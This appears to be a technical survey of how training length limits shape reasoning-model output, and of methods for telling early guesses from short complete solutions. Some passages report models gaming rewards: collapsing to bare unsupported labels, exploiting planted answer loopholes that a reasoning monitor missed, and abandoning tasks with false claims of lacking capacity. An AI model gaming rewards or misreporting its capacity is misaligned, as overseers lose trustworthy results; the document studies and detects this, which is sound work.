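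The stopping rule shows how strongly the reward then favoured a bare label, given without reasoning. A well-formatted answer earned 4 points if it was right and lost 2 if it was wrong, while a truncated attempt lost at least 3. If a bare label is right 73% of the time, reasoning earns more only if it finishes in time with the right label in more than about 77% of attempts. The model would therefore have had an incentive to stop reasoning even if only a few of its attempts reached the limit.

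Similar collapses have happened in runs where the researchers blamed the reward rather than a length limit. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the explanations of a model that labeled content true or false shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some were meaningless. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses under plain GRPO shrank to almost nothing by the end of training.

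*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports another collapse, in a GRPO run on a single training example for which bare final answers earned a high reward. Average response length fell from 510.7 tokens to 45.7 in 58 steps, with most of the drop in the first 20, and accuracy then fell on several mathematics tests. The model had replaced reasoning with unsupported answers because the training example was badly chosen.

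### Responses that grow to fill the limit

Tang and colleagues observed the opposite trend in *Ring-Zero*. They began with base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained to reason, and which tend to write short responses. The responses kept getting longer during reinforcement learning, a trend they call "length inertia".

They demonstrate it in two ways on their smaller model, which has 104 billion parameters. In the comparison of limits, responses were nearly twice as long with a limit of 32,000 tokens as with 16,000, for a marginal gain in reward. The model wrote more on all problems, not only the difficult ones. They also tracked easy questions that the model already answered correctly on its first attempt, and its responses to them kept growing too.

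Neither experiment shows guessing, but the comparison suggests that a limit can restrain growth in length without making outputs shorter. The growth that the 16,000-token limit held back was mostly redundant.

Tang and colleagues attribute the growth in response length to summing the updates over all tokens, which gives a long correct attempt a larger total update than a short one. When they divided by length instead, response length stayed flat.

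This can't fully explain the growth on easy questions, because a group in which every attempt is right gives no push in either direction. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a model on questions it solved in every attempt at the start of training. Length still grew on both the training questions and held-out ones. Words such as "however" and "wait", which often open a new round of checking, became more common on easy and hard problems alike.

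The growth on easy questions probably spills over from harder ones, where extra checking sometimes earned a reward. Likewise, if the limit keeps penalising long attempts at hard problems, the model will probably become briefer on easy ones too, including those that never came near the limit.

Some reward schemes add to the pressure toward longer responses. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) reports that 90 steps of GRPO improved performance on AIME by more than 10%. Responses grew throughout despite a cap on length, and wrong answers grew faster than right ones because the reward favoured longer thinking when the answer was wrong. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) describes an earlier run by Yeo and colleagues in which responses grew so fast that the limit cut off 52.9% of them by step 54, and performance suffered badly. The paper treats this as a warning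 about designing length rewards.

### A printed example of a guess

Tang and colleagues also print a response from their trillion-parameter model that ends in a guess. The question is how many triangles there are in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal drawn. The model starts counting, writes that the task is complicated, and mentions the time it has spent and the ambiguity of the question. It then gives "an educated guess" of 20, which is the number of halves the diagonal makes by splitting ten small squares.

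The right answer is 110. Each triangle needs one horizontal line, one vertical line and the diagonal. There are 11 × 11 = 121 pairs of horizontal and vertical lines, but 11 of those pairs cross on the diagonal, so they form no triangle.

Tang and colleagues call this behaviour "context anxiety". In their account, the model abandons its reasoning as it nears its perceived token limit, because an unfinished response scores nothing. Their reward encourages this by giving one point for a correct answer and another for the required format, so a complete but wrong response scores 1 and a truncated one scores 0. If a guess is right with probability $g$ and further work produces a finished, correct answer with probability $c$, guessing scores $1 + g$ on average and continuing scores $2c$. Even a guess with no chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than continuing whenever $c$ is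 below one half.

The example shows an early guess, but one response can't show how common the behaviour is. The model also gives time and ambiguity as its reasons and doesn't mention tokens. In another response in the paper, the model decides to "wing it and go with 2", and Tang and colleagues suspect that such phrases come from internet forums in the pretraining data. The length limit may therefore not be the reason a model writes like a person who is guessing.

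Researchers have used the same term for a related behaviour in finished models. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tested six reasoning models from 2025 on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, at sizes that fitted well within the models' token limits. Claude Sonnet 3.7 abandoned the task and claimed that it lacked the capacity to finish in 73.4% of its failures, compared with 66.3% for DeepSeek R1 and only 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models that said they lacked capacity overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24%.

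These models gave up without guessing, and the experiment did not vary the length limits used in their training. The experiment is evidence that models misjudge how much room they need, which would make them more likely to stop early, but it doesn't link the misjudgement to truncation in training.

### What pushes length down, and what pushes it up

An update favours whatever distinguished the successful attempts in a group from the others, so if the successful attempts were shorter or longer, the model's responses drift in the same direction. A length limit can push the model towards shorter responses because it guarantees that the longest attempts fail.

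The starting length is therefore the first thing to check. For example, a base model might usually write 500 tokens under a limit of 16,000. In a group of eight attempts, six might be about that long, with one of them right, while the other two run to 1,500 tokens and are both right. The long attempts then have an average advantage of +1.29 and the short ones −0.43, so training makes responses longer. Another model might usually write 12,000 tokens without a limit but be trained with a limit of 8,000. If four of its eight attempts finish, two of them correctly, and the limit cuts off the other four, the finished attempts average +0.58 and the truncated ones −0.58, so training makes responses shorter.

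The published runs fit this pattern. The model trained by He and colleagues started with responses well above its length limit, and they got shorter. When the limit was raised to 16,000 tokens in a later stage, the responses immediately began to lengthen again. The models trained by Tang and colleagues started with short responses, and their limit doubled every 800 steps, which left room for growth.

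This also explains why He and colleagues' responses shrank even though both projects summed their updates over tokens, which Tang and colleagues identify as the cause of growing length. Summing gives the longest attempts the most weight, whether the update makes them more or less likely. In He and colleagues' first stage, the longest attempts were truncated and had negative advantages, so the extra weight pushed length down harder. In *Ring-Zero*, long attempts succeeded more often, so the extra weight pushed length up.

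Harder problems reward longer reasoning as long as most attempts fit under the limit. Once the necessary reasoning no longer fits, only unusually short attempts can score, so further training favours brevity on problems that need longer reasoning. The losses Liu and colleagues report on AIME are consistent with this.

The truncation rate is only a rough measure of how much of this pressure a run is under. The effect was mild in Yang and colleagues' run, where the rate was 10%, and responses shortened substantially at rates of 35% to 45%. Near 100%, the model has hardly any reward left to learn from. A high rate also doesn't guarantee that responses will get shorter. In Yeo and colleagues' run, the rate rose past 50% because responses were still growing rapidly.

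Reinforcement learning also often shortens the responses of models that initially write long ones. In *GlyphBench*, a model's average response under a test budget of 32,000 tokens fell from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700 after training. The truncation rate fell from 22.6% to 6.5%, and accuracy rose. Training the same model on mathematics or code also reduced truncation.

Models trained under a length limit seem more likely to collapse to a bare answer, rather than a shorter solution, when the bare answer can earn much of the reward. In the mathematics runs, where answers are mostly hard to guess, tight limits cut length by about half to two thirds, but the models kept reasoning. The collapses in forecasting and content moderation came on tasks with two possible answers, where a label alone could earn most of the available reward. The two groups of runs also differ in model, algorithm and reward,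 so the comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would train one model on the same problems under the same length limit, once with two options and once with an open answer.

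## How can output lengths reveal the effect of a limit?

The full distribution of output lengths can sometimes show whether a model is shortening its reasoning or guessing, which the average length can't. Suppose a model trained under a 16,000-token limit gives many of its answers between tokens 15,000 and 16,000, and most of them are wrong. Nothing in the problems themselves would explain a cluster in that range, so the model is probably responding to the limit. This check misses a model that guesses after 50 tokens, because its answers don't cluster near the limit.

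### The length check

The check takes four steps:

1. Log the length, the stop reason and the correctness of every attempt.
2. Plot the lengths of right, wrong and truncated attempts separately, with bins narrow enough to show a cluster a few hundred tokens wide just below the limit.
3. Throughout training, track the truncation rate, the finished-answer accuracy and the share of attempts that end in the last 1,000 tokens or so before the limit.
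4. Repeat the measurements on the model as it was before training, with the same problems and a larger test budget, in case the cluster was already there.

Developers need the stop reason because length alone is ambiguous. Under a 16,000-token limit, a response of exactly 16,000 tokens may have been cut off or may have finished on its last permitted token. Jiang and colleagues could not distinguish the two cases in their records, so they counted every response that reached their cap as unfinished. Generation software can report the stop reason. Google Cloud's documentation page *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* lists one value for text that reached a natural stopping point or a developer-configured stop sequence, and another for text that reached the maximum number of output tokens.

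A histogram of response lengths can mislead if the prompt and the response share one token limit. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025), which trained a model to write the hardware description language Verilog, capped the two together at 16,384 tokens. Prompts ran to 1,500 tokens, so a truncated response could have any length from about 14,900 tokens upwards, and the histogram has two tall bars at its right edge instead of one. A reader could mistake the left one for a cluster of hurried answers. Plotting the number of tokens each attempt had left avoids this.

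Training software already logs most of the data needed for the third step. For example, TRL is an open-source library from Hugging Face that includes GRPO. The *TRL documentation* lists the truncation rate, the average length of all attempts and the average length of those that ended with the end-of-sequence token. It doesn't list accuracy on finished answers, but if right answers score one and everything else scores zero, that accuracy is the average reward divided by one minus the truncation rate.

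The truncation rate is worth checking first. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a team that trained a model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and got a flat reward. A cap of 256 tokens had truncated every attempt, so no attempt could score, although the reward function, the learning rate and the algorithm were more obvious suspects. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, about 3% of attempts were truncated and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. This was a case of reward starvation, and the model showed no sign of guessing or shortening its output.

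*Fewer Tokens, More Answers* (2026) reports enough data to distinguish giving better answers from finishing more of them. Its model answers questions about driving scenes seen from several cameras, with a limit of 256 tokens per response at test time. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave a readable answer to 313 of 400 questions, and 222 of those answers were correct. The other 87 responses all stopped at exactly 256 tokens, usually while describing camera frames. After training, the model gave 361 readable answers, of which 255 were correct, and its average response length fell from 79 tokens to 36.

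Overall accuracy rose from 55.5% to 63.75%, but accuracy on finished answers hardly moved, from 70.9% to 70.6%. The model finished 48 more answers and got a net 33 more right, or 69%. That is close to its accuracy on the questions it could already finish, so the result shows that it shortened its reasoning rather than guessed. Blind guesses would probably have done worse, although this argument is weaker for questions with very few possible answers.

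A score that treats every unfinished response as wrong therefore rewards brevity itself. *Settle* (2026), which trains models to stop sooner, gives an example with a test budget of 16,000 tokens. Its version of Qwen3-4B used 39.9% fewer tokens than the original and finished more often, which raised its accuracy from 93.89% to 94.38% when unfinished responses counted as wrong. But it was slightly worse at solving the problems. When the test forced unfinished responses to give an answer, it scored 94.73% and the original scored 95.23%.

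### Truncated attempts have unknown lengths

If a limit of 8,000 tokens cuts off an attempt, the developer knows only that the attempt would have been longer than 8,000 tokens. Statisticians call this a right-censored observation. Survival times are also right-censored when a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive, because researchers know only that those patients lived past the end of the trial.

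Dropping the attempts that the limit cuts off underestimates the average length, and so does counting them as if they had ended at the limit. Suppose that 60 of 100 attempts finish, with an average length of 4,000 tokens, and an 8,000-token limit cuts off the other 40. Dropping the 40 gives an average of 4,000 tokens, and counting them as 8,000 each gives 5,600. If they would have averaged 14,000 without the limit, the true average is 8,000.

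Leaving out truncated attempts can even make responses seem to be getting longer when they are getting shorter. Suppose that after some training 95 attempts finish, averaging 4,800 tokens, and the limit cuts off the other five. The average without truncated attempts has risen from 4,000 to 4,800, while the average with them counted at the limit has fallen from 5,600 to 4,960. Responses have almost certainly become shorter, because the five truncated attempts would have to average nearly 70,000 tokens to keep the true average at 8,000.

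Nagpal (2025), in *Estimation of Language Model Generation Length*, proposes the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard tool from survival analysis. At each length $\ell_i$ where some attempt finishes, let $n_i$ be the number of attempts still running and $d_i$ the number that finish there. The estimated share of attempts that finish within $L$ tokens is

$$\hat F(L) = 1 - \prod_{i:\,\ell_i \le L}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

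For example, take five attempts whose prompts leave them different amounts of room. Two finish, at 100 and 200 tokens, and the other three are cut off at 150, 300 and 400 tokens. Each truncated attempt counts as running until it is cut off, then leaves the calculation. At token 100, one of the five running attempts finishes, so the estimated share still unfinished is 4/5. At token 200, one of the three attempts still running finishes, so that share falls to 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. An estimated 47% of attempts therefore finish within 200 tokens. Dropping the truncated attempts would give 100%, and counting them as finished when they were cut off would give 60%.

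Nagpal tested the method on chatbot conversations with known lengths by limiting prompt and response together to 512 tokens. In the test split, 49.1% of responses were actually at most 256 tokens long. Dropping truncated responses gave an estimate of 65.3%, counting them as complete gave 59.8%, and Kaplan-Meier gave 46.6%. Kaplan-Meier relies on the cut-off being independent of the response's full length. A shared limit violates that condition if long prompts tend to need long answers.

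Most of the training runs described so far gave every attempt the same limit, which makes the calculation much simpler. No attempt is cut off before that limit, so for any length below it, the product reduces to the share of all attempts, including truncated ones, that have finished by that length. Counting each truncated attempt as exactly as long as the limit also gives the correct number of tokens used. But no estimator can recover the average natural length from these data alone, because they don't show how long the truncated attempts would have run.

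Evaluation responses collected under one cap can show how many correct answers a smaller cap would have lost, but not how many a larger cap would have recovered. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) collected 45,000 responses under a cap of 65,536 tokens and re-scored them as if the cap had been 32,768. Under the smaller cap, one of the three models would have lost two correct answers, another five, and the third none.

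In that study, though, most of the unfinished responses had no answer to recover. Only 31 responses reached the limit, and in 25 of them the last 4,096 tokens were an exact loop. Four of those loops repeated a single token. Raising the limit therefore does not always help, and a developer should read a sample of the unfinished responses first.

### Right, wrong or unfinished

A Kaplan-Meier curve shows when attempts end but not whether their answers are right. Jiang and colleagues account for correctness in CRATER (Competing Risks Analysis of Token Expenditure in Reasoning), a November 2026 framework built on the competing-risks analysis introduced earlier. At every length, each response is finished and right, finished and wrong, or unfinished, and the probabilities of these three states add up to one.

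The framework's central quantity is the *hazard*, the rate at which responses that are still running end in a particular way. For a window of, say, 1,000 tokens, a simple version is

$$h_{\text{right}} = \frac{\text{attempts that end with a right answer in the window}}{\text{attempts still running when the window starts}}$$

and $h_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same with wrong answers. Dividing by the attempts still running makes windows comparable. Otherwise late windows would look quiet just because few attempts get that far.

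Jiang and colleagues built CRATER to predict, before generation, how likely a model is to answer a question within a given budget, and to choose a model and budget accordingly. At hypothetical token prices, it cut costs by 53% compared with sending every question to the strongest model, while accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.4%. They did not train any model under a length limit or look for guesses. Using hazards to find guesses is an inference from their framework, and nobody has validated it in the work described here.

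Their data are still useful as a baseline for late answers. They collected 278,700 responses to mathematics problems from ten models, with a cap of 4,096 tokens and thinking mode off. In all ten, the hazard of right answers rose early and then declined. In five, the hazard of wrong answers eventually overtook it. Long responses tend to be on problems that are hard for the model, so a growing share of wrong answers as length increases is normal and does not by itself indicate guessing.

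The models also failed in different ways. On 13,870 responses each, Qwen2.5 14B gave 3,041 wrong answers and hit the cap 23 times, while Qwen3.5 9B gave 285 wrong answers and hit the cap 1,350 times. Qwen2.5 14B, the older model, produced many wrong answers and few cap hits while writing about 530 tokens on average, thousands below the cap. A developer who saw the same pattern after training a model under a limit might suspect guessing.

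### A rush of answers before the limit

Suppose a model trains under a limit of 16,000 tokens and makes 260 attempts. In each window of 1,000 tokens up to token 15,000, about 5% of the unfinished attempts end, and 45% of those that end are right. About 120 attempts are still unfinished at token 15,000. It would be suspicious if 60 of them ended in the last 1,000 tokens and only 6 of those were right.

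| Outcome in the last 1,000 tokens | Expected from earlier windows | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2.7 (2.25%) | 6 (5%) |
| Wrong answer | 3.3 (2.75%) | 54 (45%) |
| Still unfinished | 114 (95%) | 60 (50%) |

The hazard of right answers has about doubled, and the hazard of wrong answers has risen sixteenfold. The last window has 54 more endings than expected, and only about 3 of them (6%) are right. Guessing is still worthwhile under the stopping rule, because a 6% chance of being right is better than the 2.25% chance that an attempt still working at token 15,000 will finish correctly before the limit.

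Most of this would be hard to see in the usual training curves. Compared with a run in which the last window had followed the earlier trend, the truncation rate is 23% instead of 44% and the average reward is 0.265 instead of 0.253, which both look like progress. Accuracy among finished answers is about 35% instead of 45%. That is a warning sign, but newly finished responses to hard problems could cause the same drop.

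The rise in the ending rate is better evidence of the limit's effect than the low accuracy. The late answers could be wrong because the problems are hard, but difficulty can't easily explain why ten times as many attempts suddenly end. If anything, the attempts still running at token 15,000 should take longer to finish. The developer chose the 16,000-token limit, so there is no reason for solutions to finish just before it unless the model has learned something about the limit.

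A smooth curve lacks this feature. If the ending rate rises gradually from 5% to 8% over several thousand tokens while accuracy falls from 45% to 35%, the growing difficulty of the remaining problems is enough to explain both changes. But the model could still be guessing. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues' classifier results suggest that models track their output length only roughly, so their guesses might be spread over thousands of tokens and blend into the curve.

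A rush can also be harmless. If 60 attempts ended in the last window and 27 of them were right, the accuracy would match the earlier 45%, and the more likely explanation would be that the model shortens its work by dropping its final checks and writing up the answer it has. A prompt that states the limit, or software that tells the model to wrap up, can also produce a rush, and a late guess may then be what the developer wants.

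Attempts at the same problem are not independent, which limits how much we can trust such a result. With 16 attempts per problem, the 120 late attempts could come from as few as eight problems, and one odd problem could account for much of the rush. Jiang and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole problems, with all their attempts, when they estimate uncertainty.

CRATER fits smoothed curves that can change slope only at preset lengths, the last of them 256 tokens before the cap, and it penalises changes of slope. This is sensible for prediction, but it would blur a sudden rise in stopping in the last hundred tokens, so raw counts are better for detecting the effect of a limit.

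### Estimating a limit from outside

Companies often don't publish their training length limits, so outsiders have to infer them from a model's behaviour. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, needed such an estimate for their method, which splits reasoning into several rounds. They argue that if a model generally finishes within some length, that length is roughly its training limit, because they expect a model trained to finish in time to keep doing so when tests allow longer outputs.

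One paper reports in an appendix that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 finished 99.17% of its responses to problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, within 16,000 tokens, although its stated context window is 262,144. The paper concludes that the model's developers probably trained it to write up to about 16,000 tokens and that the rest of the window is for long inputs.

The termination rate is a reasonable guide to how many tokens the model will use, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the limit. A rate of 99% at 16,000 tokens would be at least as high at 32,000 or 64,000. The same appendix reports a rate of 99.79% for Polaris-4B at 90,000 tokens, a budget taken from the model's published recommendations. A single high rate therefore shows only that the model rarely writes more than the budget allows. Measuring the rate at several budgets would show where it levels off, which would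 be better evidence of the limit's effect.

Even that length can be far above or below the limit. The first model in *ThinkPrune* (Hou et al.) still averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME after a last round of training under a 2,000-token limit, so an outsider estimating the limit from its output would have guessed at least 2.8 times the true value. In *DLER* (2025), by contrast, response length levelled off at about 2,000 tokens under a 4,000-token limit, because easy problems dominated the training signal and the model settled on very short responses to them. When the researchers changed the sampling of problems to correct this, length fell at first and then rose to use the available tokens.

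A high termination rate also can't show why responses end. The model may have learned from short examples before reinforcement learning began. And since a guess counts as finished, like a full solution, a limit that taught a model to guess would raise the termination rate.

Wu and colleagues counted a response as finished if it contained a boxed answer. This is only a proxy for the stop reason, because a model could box an intermediate result and carry on, or end without a box. The model's response lengths on one competition also may not be typical of its lengths on other tasks.

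### Readings that mislead

A tight test budget can make a model look better than it is. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In a run with a budget of 1,024 tokens, the model recommended walking in 45–95% of its thinking-mode responses, depending on the system prompt. This suggested that thinking reduced the error. But 35 thinking-mode responses contained no recommendation, and 31 of those ran out of tokens before the model finished thinking.

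Jo generated the thinking-mode responses again with a limit of 4,096 tokens. None was truncated, and the model recommended walking in 85–100% of them. Thinking had appeared to help because the scoring measured how often the model gave the wrong answer, so a missing answer counted as a success. Mathematics tests usually have the opposite problem, because a missing answer counts as a failure.

Software that extracts answers can find one in an unfinished response, so the measured accuracy of truncated responses depends heavily on the extraction rules as well as on the model. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested a model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with a limit of 512 tokens per response. Responses that ended naturally were right 99.0% of the time, and truncated ones 31.8%, because the extraction rules recovered partial answers from them. With a limit of 128 tokens, almost no truncated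 response contained an answer.

The accuracy figures in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) need the same care. They come from running DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 200 past AIME problems with a limit of 10,000 tokens. In the original run, 56.5% of responses finished, and accuracy was 96.5% for those and 11.5% for the rest. In a rerun, 62% finished, and the accuracies were 90.3% and 6.6%.

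Some unfinished responses count as right because, when the software finds no boxed answer, it tries other patterns and finally takes the last number in the text. Oladri and colleagues think the model got some old problems right this way because it had partly memorised the answers. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's training data ended, none of the 19 unfinished responses was right. Another possible explanation for the older problems is that the last number happened to be right.

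The AIME 2025 test also shows why accuracy on finished answers isn't enough on its own. The model finished only problems it could solve, so all 11 finished responses were correct. Accuracy on finished answers therefore rose from 90.3% to 100%, even though overall accuracy fell from 58.5% to 36.7%.

The gap between finished and unfinished responses is weak evidence about the effect of limits in training, because the model learned by imitation and its finished answers were too accurate to be mostly guesses. The researchers also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. DeepSeek advises against it because it can cause repetition. Oladri and colleagues acknowledge that some unfinished responses might have finished with far more tokens.

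Early guessing is hardest to detect from output lengths when responses end far below the limit. In the forecasting run described earlier, responses collapsed to nine tokens, so a plot of their lengths has no cluster near the limit. The only sign is a sudden drop in length during training. The collapse in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* is harder to spot because responses shrank steadily after a brief plateau.

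A short response is also not necessarily a guess. The *DLER* model wrote about half of what its limit allowed, and the paper gives no evidence that its answers lacked support. Telling a compact 2,000-token solution from a fabricated one of the same length requires tests on the reasoning itself.

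## How can a guess be told from a short but complete solution?

A model that used to write 6,000 tokens on a problem and now writes 2,000 may have cut repetition, or it may have stopped partway and given a candidate answer. Checking whether the answer is correct can't distinguish the two, because candidate answers are sometimes right. Most tests therefore vary the amount of reasoning before the answer and check whether the answer changes.

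For example, a tester can take a finished attempt with a correct answer, cut its reasoning at several points and have the model answer several times from each cut. On a problem with an open answer, these are the patterns to expect:

| Attempt | Answers with no reasoning | Answers from half the reasoning | Answers after redoing the last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short but complete solution | Mostly wrong | Mixed | Mostly right |
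| Lucky guess | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong |
| Answer the model knew at once | Mostly right | Mostly right | Mostly right |

If the original answer was wrong, the tester can check whether the new answers agree with it. A derivation with an early arithmetic slip should keep leading to the same wrong number, while guesses should vary more. All these patterns are harder to see on multiple-choice questions, because even guesses often agree when there are only four options.

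### Letting the model continue

The most direct test is to prevent the model from ending its response and see whether more reasoning changes its answer. However, models tend to stay with an answer once their reasoning leans towards it. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, took unfinished reasoning from which a Qwen3 model gave a wrong answer and let the model continue. It reached the right answer in 26.5–38.2% of cases, depending on the test, compared with 20.0–30.1% when it had to answer at once. In 35.8–55.8% of cases it ended on the same wrong answer, so an answer that stays the same after more reasoning may still lack support.

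One test is to remove the answer and the last part of the reasoning, then check whether the model reaches the same answer again. Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, collected attempts by two 30-billion-parameter models at a public set of mathematics problems. They kept the first 90% of the reasoning in each attempt and had the model finish it several times. For short, correct attempts at the hardest problems, as few as 74% of the new endings were right. The shorter the original attempt, the less reliably the new endings matched its result.

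About a quarter of those short attempts would have been guesses if a complete solution always led back to the right answer and a guess never did. Both assumptions are only approximately true, because the last tenth can contain real work in which the model makes a mistake, and a model may make the same lucky guess repeatedly. The experiment also didn't vary the length limit in training, so it shows that short correct answers often lack support, but not that a limit caused this.

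Where the reasoning is cut also matters. Qian and colleagues found that the first 99% of the reasoning often includes the final answer, so the new endings nearly always agree. If very little of the reasoning is kept, the test measures how hard the problem is rather than how good the attempt was.

### Forcing an answer early

A tester can also stop the reasoning at a chosen point and have the model answer immediately. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, did this with Qwen3-32B on a problem about two people whose ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. The question is how old the older one will be in 10 years. Left to finish, the model reasoned for 1,060 tokens and correctly answered 109. When forced to answer early, it gave 99 after 0 and 128 tokens, 112 after 256, 119 after 384, and 109 after 512, 768 and 1,024.

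The initial 99 is Allen's present age, so the model had solved most of the problem without any written reasoning and left out the last step. A response that stopped after 256 tokens and gave 112 would be an early guess, while one that stopped after 512 tokens and gave 109 would be a complete solution at half the length.

Dong and colleagues call a question *lost* if the model answers it correctly with full reasoning but incorrectly after stopping early. This measure would also be useful for models trained under a length limit, because it excludes questions the model would have failed anyway.

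A model's accuracy without reasoning is a better baseline for guessing than random choice. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, a blind pick is right 10% of the time. Carlon and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B was right 50.4% of the time with no reasoning, 60.0% with its reasoning cut off at 512 tokens and 76.8% with its full reasoning. If the model scored 55% after training to shorten its reasoning, it would be far above chance, but its reasoning would have added very little.

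One way to test whether a model's reasoning improves its accuracy is to replace it with reasoning about a different question. In one experiment, doing this to partial reasoning lowered accuracy by about 18 points for both models tested. If a model were guessing and its short reasoning didn't affect the answer, this swap should make little difference.

A related method uses forced answers to find reward hacking. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) planted loopholes in training, such as the correct answer disguised as a problem number. They then cut each response off at successive points, forced an answer at each one, and plotted the average reward against the share of reasoning used. Models that exploited a loophole earned the reward even when cut off near the start of their reasoning. In the mathematics test with the disguised answer, this method's detection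 score was close to a perfect 1, while that of a larger model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating levelled off near 0.7. Reasoning length did not distinguish models that cheated from those that didn't, because it changed in similar ways in both.

An early guess would produce a different curve. There is no hidden answer to find, so the average reward should stay low to the end of the reasoning, as in the lucky-guess row of the table. A detector that looks for high early rewards would miss it. The method also fails when there is no reasoning to cut. Wang and colleagues had to leave out one small model because it had stopped reasoning, and the forecasting model that collapsed to nine tokens would have to be left out for the same reason.

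### Comparing runs at the same length

One test is to compare the model with its more verbose version after the same number of tokens, while both are still working. The model should be further along if it has become more efficient, and about equally far along if it has only learned to stop earlier.

Carlon and colleagues compared paired runs of Qwen3-14B with and without a prompt that announced a token limit and asked for concision. They used 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and 500 from MMLU-Pro. The prompt shortened typical reasoning by 12–17%. When they cut both runs at the same point, the accuracy differences ranged from −0.5 to +1.3 points on GPQA Diamond and from −0.9 to +2.0 on MMLU-Pro.

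So the model stopped sooner without reasoning better per token. It probably wasn't guessing more, though, because by 16,384 tokens, when almost every run had finished, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was still within 0.1 points of its accuracy with the ordinary prompt. The size of the announced limit also had little effect on length. When the limit rose 32-fold, the model's median length on GPQA Diamond rose only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925.

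Another prompt, asking for concise reasoning and an early usable answer, did change the reasoning. With a cutoff at 512 tokens, it raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59.7% to 63.5%. Among pairs in which neither run had finished, accuracy was still 2.7 points higher with this prompt, so finishing sooner doesn't explain the whole gain. With a cutoff at 2,048 tokens, the gain was only 1.0 point, which could be noise.

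The largest differences came from OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. When a low- or medium-effort run finished, its answer was 14.5–26.3 points more accurate than the answer forced from a high-effort run after the same number of tokens. This is evidence that lower effort doesn't just cut the same reasoning short and guess, but it doesn't show that each token of lower-effort reasoning is more useful. At 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished. Pairs in which both runs were still working contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points to the gap. High-effort runs could also be more accurate if they were allowed to finish.

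The short answers were often confidently wrong. In 20.9–36.0% of the finished lower-effort runs, the model gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000, compared with 0.2–11.7% of the interrupted high-effort runs. Low confidence is therefore not a reliable way to identify a guess, since a model can be fully confident in an answer it has not established.

These experiments changed prompts and settings, not training. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Each model answered every problem eight times under a fixed token budget. Yang then measured separately how much of the gains came from finishing more often and how much came from finished answers being more accurate.

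In four cases, the starting model often reached the training limit before answering. On physics problems, these models' scores rose by an average of 7.8 points because they finished more often, and by only 0.2 because their finished answers were more accurate. The 0.2 underestimates the improvement in accuracy because the newly finished problems are harder. When Yang measured accuracy only on problems that both the starting and trained models finished, this part of the gain was 2.1 points. Widespread guessing should have lowered that figure.

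All 16 other models also became more accurate on the physics problems that both versions finished, 12 of them clearly so. This is good evidence against a general habit of guessing. It is weaker evidence for hard problems, because the comparison leaves out those on which the original model reached the length limit, where guessing would earn the most reward under the stopping rule.

Yang also trained an 8-billion-parameter model and counted backtracking words such as "wait" and "actually". Training halved the number of these words per response, while accuracy stayed the same on problems that the model finished both before and after training, which shows that the model had shortened its reasoning.

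### Finding where the model commits to an answer

Making a model answer after each sentence of its reasoning shows when its answer settles. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did this for three models on four sets of mathematics, logic and science problems. They recorded the model's confidence in each forced answer and called the sentence where it rose most the *commitment boundary*. In gpt-oss-20b the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually settled in a single step. Google's Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

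Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025. Changing a fifth of the numbers after the boundary left the answer the same in 95% of runs, compared with only 61% when they changed a fifth of those before it. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the runs with early changes ended at the boundary and the model had no later text in which to recover, but the work before the boundary clearly mattered.

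They also trained a small classifier on the models' internal activations to tell whether a model had no answer yet, a temporary one or its final one. On problems similar to its training data, it found the boundary within two sentences in 92% of gpt-oss-20b's responses and 98% of Qwen3-14B's, but only 62% of Gemma's. On other test sets, it placed the boundary too early in up to 21% of responses.

Such a classifier could flag early guesses, since they should end before the model has reached a final answer. None of the work described here tests this on a model trained under a tight length limit. The classifier's training data is also a poor fit, because Scalena and colleagues kept only responses in which reasoning raised the model's confidence by at least 0.5, which excluded answers that gained nothing from the reasoning.

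Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, kept such cases. They made models answer after each sentence of their reasoning on multiple-choice, numerical, search and tool-selection tasks. Qwen3-4B changed its answer at some point in only 32% of queries, and on average it wrote another 760 tokens after its last change. In about half of the multiple-choice questions, the answer without reasoning was already the final one.

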